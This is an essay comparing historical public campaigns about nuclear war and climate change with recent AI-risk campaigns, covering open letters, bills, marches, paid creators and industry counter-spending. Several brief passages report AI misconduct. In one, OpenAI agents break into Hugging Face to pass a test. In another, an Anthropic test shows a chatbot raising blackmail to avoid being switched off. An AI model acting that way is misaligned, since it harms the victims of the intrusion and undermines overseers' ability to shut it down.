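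*Based on Fiske's review.*

A 1970 study found that an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similarly made people more anxious without changing the policies they preferred. Fiske thinks that drawing people's attention to an issue strengthens whatever reaction they already have. *The Day After* also had little room to raise support for arms control, since 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. The film didn't discuss policy or tell viewers what they could do.

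In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) argued that polls about government policy had understated the film's influence. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This is hard to reconcile with Kim Witte's theory of fear appeals, which predicts that frightened people will turn away from a threat if they doubt they can do anything about it. However, stating an intention takes little effort, and people did not follow through by writing letters.

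The result on efficacy also conflicts with Fiske's review, which found essentially no change. Schofield and Pavelchak had no control group to resolve this conflict, and could hardly have found one, because many of the effects appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. They attributed this to the publicity around it. Other news may have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

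### One viewer in the White House

Ronald Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before it was shown to the public. In *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that America must have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. A disarmament campaigner would have agreed about preventing nuclear war but not about the need for a deterrent.

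By 18 November, Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in another *Diary Entry* (1983). He planned to "take it over" by sending his secretary of state, George Shultz, onto ABC straight after the broadcast to argue that the film showed why the government should carry on as before. Shultz appeared, and when the presenter, Ted Koppel, asked what ordinary citizens could do, Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies.

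Only one change surprised Crossen and colleagues, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Some of the people they interviewed after the film may have stayed to watch Shultz, so he could have caused the effect rather than the drama. Antinuclear groups had hoped to use ABC's enormous audience, but the government spoke to those viewers first.

Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After*, an article named after the film, that the events of that autumn, including Reagan's viewing, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but much weaker evidence that it changed his policy, because he had begun saying in April 1982, 18 months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

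He had other reasons to be alarmed. On 1 September a Soviet jet had shot down a Korean airliner. On the day he wrote the second entry, his defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he found "most sobering". In the same entry, he wrote that the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid" about being attacked that someone ought to reassure them. The film may have made the briefing more vivid, or he might have reacted just as strongly without seeing the film.

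### A demand that fitted on a ballot paper

The United States already had a large antinuclear movement when the film came out. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* traces the movement's origins to Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher. In 1979 the main peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to call instead for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them. The change was important because most Americans supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one. The organisers also chose a clean-cut coordinator and put their headquarters in St Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast.

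In June 1982 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* estimates its size at about 750,000, and The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) at about a million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.5% of the US population. The movement also delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures and got its proposal onto ballots covering about a third of the electorate.

Voters backed a nuclear freeze in eight of nine states and in the District of Columbia, rejecting it only in Arizona, according to the political scientist Austin Ranney's count in a folder of White House papers (Reagan Library, *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*). His figures add up to 9.9 million votes in favour and 7.0 million against, or 58% support. Support averaged 72% in five national polls in 1983.

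Some of the difference may come from the choice of states, although the movement was generally strongest in the North and West, where most of those states were. Reagan and his officials had also campaigned against the measures. Polls measured support when there was little opposition, and that support probably shrank a little once opposition arrived, as it did when AI Impacts added counterarguments to its messages.

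Ranney noted that the freeze referendums did not draw unusually many voters. Turnout averaged 37.6%, compared with 40.2% for all the referendums he studied. Wisconsin voted in September, when few people turn out, and without it the freeze average rises to 39.1%. That is close to normal, so there is no sign that fear of nuclear war brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

Some ballot proposals covered more than the freeze itself. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reproduces New Jersey's question, which also asked whether the money saved should go to "human needs and tax reduction". This offered something to both left and right, and 66% voted yes. In May 1983, the Ohio Senate passed a freeze resolution by 19 votes to 14. An amendment that would have returned all the savings to taxpayers and called for a reduction in nuclear arms instead of a freeze failed by one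 vote.

The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, and the Senate defeated one. The Democrats endorsed a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states in that year's election. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, news coverage declined, and the movement dwindled.

Wittner argues that the nuclear freeze campaign succeeded. Reagan started saying that nobody could win a nuclear war shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution. His national security adviser later recalled "a huge effort" to counter the campaign. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He and Reagan then agreed to remove medium-range missiles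 from Europe.

This is better evidence than the diary provides for the film's influence, because the decision-makers themselves mentioned the political pressure. But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and Reagan's admirers credit the same treaties to his arms build-up. The freeze movement probably changed Reagan's public statements, but its effect on the treaties is harder to tell, and he might have signed none without a willing Soviet leader.

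In the surveys Fiske reviewed, most supporters of a nuclear freeze never wrote a letter or signed a petition. Activists were only slightly more opposed to nuclear weapons than everyone else, but they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, pictured it in detail, and believed that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, believed that nobody could prevent a war but that they could live through one. The surveys can't show whether activists' confidence led to their activism or resulted from it, but they fit the idea that a campaign needs to give worried people a reason to think their efforts matter.

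### Nuclear winter and its temperatures

Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, tried to make the danger of nuclear war seem even greater. In 1971 he had noticed that a dust storm on Mars cooled the planet's surface by blocking sunlight. He and four colleagues later calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cool the Earth in the same way, an effect they called nuclear winter.

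According to Powell, Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter with the help of a public relations firm. On 30 October 1983 he explained it in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement with a claimed readership of 80 million. The next day he presented it at a Washington conference linked by satellite to Soviet scientists. The full paper did not appear in *Science* until December, although other scientists had met to review the work in April.

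The *Parade* article said that a war using 5,000 megatons of explosives would lower surface temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and farm animals, and that shelters would not save anyone. In a box headed "Something you can do", Sagan asked readers to write to Reagan and to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. Powell points out how small this remedy looks beside the disaster. But the task was specific, and *Parade* made it easy by promising to deliver the letters.

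Scientists then argued mainly about how cold it would get. Sagan's team had used a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which store heat and keep nearby land warmer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models gave much milder results, closer to autumn than to deep winter. They thought the theory no longer supported talk of human extinction, though a war could still ruin harvests and cause famine.

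Sagan damaged his own case in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across southern Asia. The wells burned for months, but the smoke did not rise high enough to have that effect. Studies using newer models, including the research behind the infographics that Ingram tested, have again predicted severe cooling after a large nuclear war.

Opponents used the dispute. Weigel (1987), a conservative writer, called nuclear winter a "scare" and an example of politicised science. But he also disliked the freeze movement, so his opinion doesn't show that anyone who had trusted Sagan stopped trusting him. To show that, pollsters would have had to ask the same question about Sagan before and after 1986.

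The way Sagan presented the theory made it easier to attack, because later calculations contradicted his most memorable number, −25°C. Crops can fail in far milder weather. If he had led with famine and given a range of temperatures, the calculations would have changed only a detail of his argument.

### Why worry about nuclear war rose and fell

Powell collected polls to find out whether this publicity frightened Americans. The most useful is a question that *Time* magazine's pollsters repeated in the same words:

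| Poll ended | Worried "a lot" about nuclear war | What had happened since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1983 | 51% | – |
| 22 September 1983 | 59% | The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner |
| 8 December 1983 | 60% | Sagan's article and *The Day After* appeared |

If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Worry therefore seems to have risen after the airliner incident and then hardly changed, despite two of the largest publicity campaigns ever about a catastrophe. Powell suggests that people were already as worried as they were going to get. That is possible, though two-fifths could still have moved up to "a lot". The short-lived effects that Fiske describes might also have faded by 8 December.

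Over the 1980s as a whole, worry mostly followed relations between the superpowers. In Powell's figures, the share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked at about 40% in 1982, a tense year in the Cold War, and fell to about 23% by 1991. He averaged polls that asked different questions, so the exact figures mean little. But *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites Gallup polls that show the same trend. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989.

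That study also found that in 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save money, after allowing for differences in income and outlook. Fear may therefore have affected how some people lived without leading them to become activists.

In a 1981 poll, 47% of respondents said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they often thought and worried about it. Powell also found that Americans ranked the economy above nuclear war as a national problem throughout the period he studied, much as they now rank the economy above AI.

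Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed surveys of high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and distinguished nuclear concern from nuclear despair. Concerned students worried often and tended to be interested in politics and willing to take part. Despairing students thought annihilation was likely and tended to distrust institutions and avoid politics. The two attitudes were unrelated, so a pollster who asks only how likely people think a catastrophe is may mistake despair for support.

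### *An Inconvenient Truth*

In 2006 Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, presented *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary based on his slide show about climate change. It earned about $24 million in American cinemas, or fewer than four million tickets at the prices of the time. Its cinema audience was far smaller than the audience of *The Day After*, though others saw it on DVD or at school. Many more people heard about it when it won an Oscar and Gore shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize.

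The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema-goers before and after they watched the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. She reported in a 2010 paper that afterwards they knew more about climate change, were more concerned about it and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A second study found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action a month later. The cinema-goers had also chosen to see a film about climate change, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people.

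In a 2011 study of the climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the economist Grant Jacobsen measured behaviour directly, using sales of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments for projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film opened, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. The two sets of areas had followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it more likely that the film caused the rise. But few people bought offsets to begin with, and there was little sign that those who bought because of the film did so again a year later.

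Trippenbach and colleagues list the film among those that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public. Its immediate effects support this claim, but Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming later fell, from 77% in January 2007 to 57% in October 2009. Gallup's polls also show a growing divide between the parties. In 1997, about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit emissions with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it.

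Some people blame Gore for the division. In Zaller's model, a Republican who recognises a Democratic politician has an easy reason to reject what he says. *Party Cues in the News* (2020), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, gives this view some support. It found that Democratic politicians' messages were common in news about climate change, and that Republican voters seemed to react against them.

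The film was probably not the main cause. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had already begun to diverge in late 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap have documented how conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies had also spent years attacking the science. The recession then gave voters other worries and politicians another argument against costly laws.

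The events of 1997 suggest that the messenger's party does matter, and that almost any prominent Democrat might have had Gore's effect. Gore's organisation tried to avoid the problem of a partisan messenger in 2008 with an advert in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican leader, sat on a sofa with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called his appearance the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. A campaign that recruits messengers from both parties can still lose one when his party's position changes.

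### Did people need to remember bombed cities?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* had an advantage over warnings about AI because people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and millions still remembered the ruined cities of the Second World War.

Memories of the Second World War faded steadily, so they cannot explain why public worry about nuclear war fell, rose and fell again. If those memories had made the danger easy to communicate, the public should have been most receptive soon after 1945. Lyons's *The Gallup Brain* reports that two months after the war, 53% of Americans thought their country could develop protection against atomic bombs. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, when most people who remembered the war were still alive. Protest revived at the start of the 1980s, when fewer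 of them were left.

Most Americans did not picture bombed cities when they thought about nuclear war. When Fiske and her colleagues asked people to imagine one, the answers contained about twice as much abstract material as concrete detail, and more about destroyed buildings than about suffering people. Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about the suffering. Younger people were also less willing than older people to accept the use of nuclear weapons, the opposite of what we would expect if personal memories of the war made people oppose them.

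Memory may still have helped in a more limited way. Nobody had to convince Americans that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, but AI campaigners must first explain how software could kill anyone. Dial-test participants who found catastrophe more plausible after hearing about the Hugging Face break-in may have needed such a precedent. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) treated the low salience of nuclear risk as a problem for campaigners to solve. Fading memories might be one reason for that low salience, and the end of the Cold War might be another.

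Other differences between the two dangers seem at least as important. A nuclear freeze would not have taken away anything voters used, and its campaigners promised it would save them money, whereas a halt to AI development would affect products people use every day and companies that can pay for adverts. The freeze also needed an agreement between only two governments, each of which could count many of the other's missiles by satellite. An agreement on AI would have to cover private companies whose most important work happens inside computers.

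### What case histories can establish about cause

Case histories can rule out some causes. For example, the film did not make Reagan start saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, because he began saying it before he saw the film. Case histories can also make a cause more believable by showing the steps between a campaign and a decision, as the officials' memories of the freeze do. However, people who took part in famous events may exaggerate the pressure they resisted or the wisdom they showed.

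The history of these campaigns doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the disarmament treaties. Wittner largely credits the peace movement and Gorbachev, Craig points to the events of autumn 1983, and others credit Reagan's missiles. All of them can be partly right, and nobody can measure the separate effects of the film or the march by rerunning the 1980s without them.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, as are the award entries behind the 60:40 rule for advertising budgets. A fairer estimate of the next film's effect would start with every film about a public danger released in a given decade, including those almost nobody watched.

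Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with warnings of mortal danger. But in 1982 nearly ten million Americans voted for a proposal meant to prevent nuclear war, and hundreds of thousands of them marched. Most had probably never expected to survive such a war, so this one case is enough to disprove a claim that people can't engage with such warnings.

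## Recent AI-risk campaigns and what they cost

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Since 2023, campaigners have put more effort into reaching the general public, through open letters, a book, adverts, marches and paid YouTube videos. They can usually say how many people signed, watched or marched, but rarely how many changed their minds.

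### Letters and signatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about a pause could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did.

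Neither text seems to have raised public concern for long, since YouGov found that people were less worried about AI ending the human race in late 2024 than in April 2023. But concern might have fallen further without them.

In October 2025 FLI went much further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The signatories include Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). The two conservatives may help the campaign more than another dozen professors would, because they make the ban harder to dismiss as a Democratic cause.

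The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic had formally backed the plan by 29 July, according to a news report listed in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026). This is the closest any of the letters has come to a visible result. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, so nobody can tell how much of the companies' support was due to their staff and how much to embarrassment over the break-in.

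The cheapest publicity came from one resignation. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic had 174.5 million views by 12 October, according to *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (Zuesse, 2026). At $50 per thousand views, the price that political practitioners quoted to Chen and colleagues, that many views would have cost an advertiser about $8.7 million. But a view on X may last a fraction of a second, and no campaign can arrange for an insider to resign.

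### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments must prevent anyone from building one. Yudkowsky and Soares asked supporters to order copies before publication, because early orders help a book reach the bestseller lists. It became a bestseller, but this is weak evidence that it persuaded people, since many of the early buyers must have agreed with it already.

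The book may have done more through the publicity around it. It gave Soares a reason to speak at events such as the one at Harvard, where estimates of the risk rose. Hank Green, a YouTube star who makes science videos, interviewed one of the authors without being paid, although he still leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Protesters in San Francisco carried placards bearing the book's title in November 2026, according to the Greek news site Zougla.

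Opponents can also use a slogan like that against campaigners. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Those posts are poor evidence that the book caused the attack, but people who say that everyone will die have good reason to condemn violence loudly and often.

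### Adverts, bills and marches

In February 2026 FLI launched "Protect What's Human", an $8 million American advertising campaign. In one advert, FLI asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. In another, it praises the hands that built America and ends by calling for AI regulation. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. The wording Combs quotes doesn't mention extinction, so FLI seems to have taken the advice to start with harms people already worry about.

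At the $7 to $100 per lasting supporter in the earlier worked example, $8 million would win somewhere between 80,000 and 1.1 million people.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has concentrated on legislators. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to *TIME* reporting quoted in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026). Ji, a critic of the bills, complains that neither sponsor's press materials disclosed this, though he acknowledges that Sobel thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons. Ji also corrected his own claim that the American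 bill was drafted in London.

The American bill would halt the training of systems that use more than 10^25 calculations until a federal review process was running, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. It was still in committee after the November elections (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. That may be easier, because Democrats won both chambers and argue that AI's rapid growth demands action (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*). ControlAI got a bill introduced without a large public following, a more concrete result than most awareness campaigns achieve.

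The marches have been small:

| March | People |
|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | About 350 |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | About 150 |
| London, November 2026 | Hundreds |

*Figures from Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco*, Zougla and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.*

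PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, organised or helped to organise the London marches, and attendance there has clearly grown. San Francisco's attendance figures are harder to interpret because a broad coalition, including people worried about their jobs, backed the July march, while the November marchers asked specifically for a treaty between the United States and China. The November march was one of about 20 rallies announced around the world. Even if all 20 had drawn 150 people each, the total would have been 3,000, whereas the nuclear freeze movement brought about 750,000 people to New York in a single day.

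### Paying people who already have an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* it sponsored received 1.8 million. On these figures, it makes little sense for a charity to build its own audience when it can pay channels that already have one. FLI reached the same conclusion. It has funded 30 media projects on AI safety since launching a programme for creators last year, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

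The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of hiring them for single videos. Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started it in San Francisco, and it pays for fellows' flights, housing and meals and gives them a stipend, according to *The Frame Fellowship*. In return, 60% of what fellows post during the programme must concern AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as extinction.

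In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Singh (2026) reports that the first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, published over 260 pieces in eight weeks and drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Many fellows' audiences grew two- to twelvefold. A second group of 14 took part from September to November 2026, and *Meet the Fellows* says that several would work with organizations such as the Center for AI Safety.

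Singh calls the first round a success, but he chose people who were already good at this, in a year when AI was constantly in the news, and some of them would have grown without the fellowship. With so many applicants, he could easily measure how much the fellowship adds by picking the best 28, drawing lots for 14 places, and comparing the two groups six months later.

Creators' skill at getting attention also tempts them to sensationalize. At an event covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, described his video on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot had raised blackmail as a way to keep itself switched on. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The title wasn't a lie, since the detail was real, but someone who read only the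 title would get a strange idea of what the laboratory test had found.

### Does it matter who pays?

Followers trust a creator partly because she seems to be giving her own opinion. Larry Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, said in User Mag's *No, Creators Don't Deserve to Be Paid for This* that paid political influencers also hurt unpaid ones, because audiences start to suspect everybody. He was talking about election campaigns, but AI campaigns face the same suspicion. Sixty percent of the first Frame fellows later received money or contracts from organisations such as FLI and ControlAI.

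Some of the money also comes from people with a stake in the industry. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Opponents say this leads the movement to promote regulation that would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, denies that the movement aims to help the laboratories, but sees "a real risk" that many campaigners are too close to them. The criticism does not fit the Sanders bill well, since a halt to training the largest models would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

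The organisers usually answer that they disclose the funding and don't interfere with the content. The Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to work in newsrooms and is partly funded by FLI, says that neither it nor its donors control what the journalists write. When its fellow at NBC News covered OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including FLI, NBC told readers about the connection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Green says he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he has interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel.

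Disclosing a video's sponsor answers the charge of deception if viewers will see the disclosure. But a funder can still influence the message without editing any videos, by choosing creators who already agree with it. The effect of disclosure on trust would be easy to test by showing people the same video with and without a line naming its sponsor.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Donors have had little to go on when choosing between all these efforts. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares health charities by what they achieve for each dollar, and Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to do the same for AI safety videos. This is the Austin Chen who later helped to found Frame, so he has an interest in creators looking like good value. Their measure is

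(views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost.

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Three quality weights then adjust the total:

- Qa is the importance of the audience. A random human being counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the American president might count as a billion. Most values should fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a veteran of the subject. If two minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, it scores 0.5.
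- Qm is how far the donor agrees with the message, from −1 to 1.

The cost includes a fair wage for unpaid work, minus anything the channel earns.

A commenter applied the unweighted version to *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, that makes

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes,

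and dividing by $20,000 gives about 228 per dollar. Both of the assumed figures are shaky. The $20,000 is a prize the film won, which may not have covered Shepherd's costs and time. And Michaël Trazzi, a creator who took part in the discussion, said that people watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. At 12%, the film's score falls to 82.

The weights matter far more. Nobody in the discussion settled on any for the film, but it could borrow those of other channels:

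| Whose weights | Combined weight | Film's score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips, rated by Abramovitch and Chen | 0.1 | 23 |
| Trazzi's YouTube channel, rated by Abramovitch and Chen | 0.2 | 46 |
| Trazzi's YouTube channel, rated by Trazzi | 2.7 | 616 |
| Robert Miles's channel, rated by Abramovitch and Chen | 12 | 2,740 |

The best score is 120 times the worst, although the film, its audience and its budget are the same in every row. The choice of scoring method also changes how Trazzi's clips rank against other channels. On his corrected figures, the clips earned about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen's weight cuts that to 16, which is worse than their estimate of 24 for a Super Bowl advert. Trazzi gave the clips a weight of 1, which leaves them at 160, among the good channels. Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, ignoring length,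 and the clips came first by a wide margin.

Some of the weights came from a narrow group of people. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all at a shared workspace in San Francisco or a local social event, to name AI safety YouTubers. They all named Miles first, which accounts for much of his high score for audience. The basic data also had large errors. Miles replied that the estimate had overstated his funding and left out most of his viewers, and that correcting both would make him more than 12 times as cost-effective.

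Abramovitch and Chen present their work as a first attempt that shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. They published everything so that others could change the numbers, which is how all these problems came to light within days. The more basic objection is that viewer-minutes don't measure persuasion. One commenter compared them to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. A minute watched by someone who has agreed for years counts as much as a minute watched by a newcomer, unless the weights happen to correct for it.

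Donors who want viewers to act can choose the less effective video if they compare only minutes watched. The channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with a much larger channel, Rational Animations, got far more views but fewer emails. People who follow a small channel about AI risk are probably unusually willing to write, so a general audience would send fewer emails per view.

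### The industry's counter-campaign

Campaigners now have well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists its main donors as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and their venture capital firm. A rival network, funded by Anthropic and donors who have not been publicly named, supports stricter rules.

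| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| FLI's planned spending on creators, per year | $1.2 million |
| FLI's "Protect What's Human" adverts | $8 million |
| Anthropic's gift to the rival network | $20 million |
| Raised by Leading the Future in the second half of 2025 | $125 million |

Most of the election adverts don't argue about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quotes Donald Trump's praise for a Republican in Utah, and another that says a Democrat in Oregon stands up to drug companies. Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026) reports that Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, over his past work for Palantir, which supplies technology to immigration officers. Presumably the sponsors doubt that praising AI wins votes.

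HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept thinks public hostility to data centres and AI deterred them. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigning works best in primaries, so the networks may simply have spent the money where it was most useful. One Republican in Montana lost his primary by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on his opponent. Campaign contact in primaries typically has an effect of about 4.5 points, so he would probably have lost anyway. But other politicians will have heard about his defeat, and there is no way to count the bills they decide not to introduce because of it.

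The industry pays creators too. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, has offered influencers thousands of dollars per video to praise American AI and warn about China while cooking or looking after their children. The influencers labelled some of the posts as adverts but did not always make clear who was paying. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers have probably been paid to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", and that most didn't disclose it. Its publisher, The Midas Project, isn't neutral, since it campaigns on AI safety and has worked with a Frame fellow. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*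 adds that there is no conclusive link to Nvidia and that OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

Some critics think that extinction warnings help the companies they are meant to restrain, because a product that could destroy the world sounds powerful to investors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, argued in a debate described in seemorerocks's *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert* that companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility for what they build. A journalist quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* says that treating AI as if it had intentions suits an industry that wants favourable regulation. She points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were only trying to pass a test, as instructed.

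The best evidence for the charge is historical. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the development of general AI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind get funding. He may have been teasing, but people who took the warnings seriously did found two of today's leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of fear of what others might build, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic because they were worried about OpenAI.

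That argument is strong for the warnings of 2014 but weaker today, when investors already know that AI is powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and said that senior people at the laboratories express more fear in private than in public. The industry's backers also pay influencers to mock the warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were such good advertising. It is more reasonable to suspect marketing when a chief executive gives the warning and then asks for rules that his own company can easily meet. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company because somebody told them to pass a test, which is very close to what campaigners have been warning about.

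### What if nothing happens?

A campaign that keeps predicting catastrophe may lose its audience if none comes. How much credibility it deserves to lose depends on how confident it was. Suppose Denise thinks it equally likely that two forecasters are right. One is a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 0.1%. The other puts it at 10%, roughly the figure that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave as a minimum when he endorsed Coxon's post. If ten years pass safely, her confidence in the second forecaster should become

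0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%,

hardly less than the 50% she started with. Had he said 90% instead, it should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999), or 9%.

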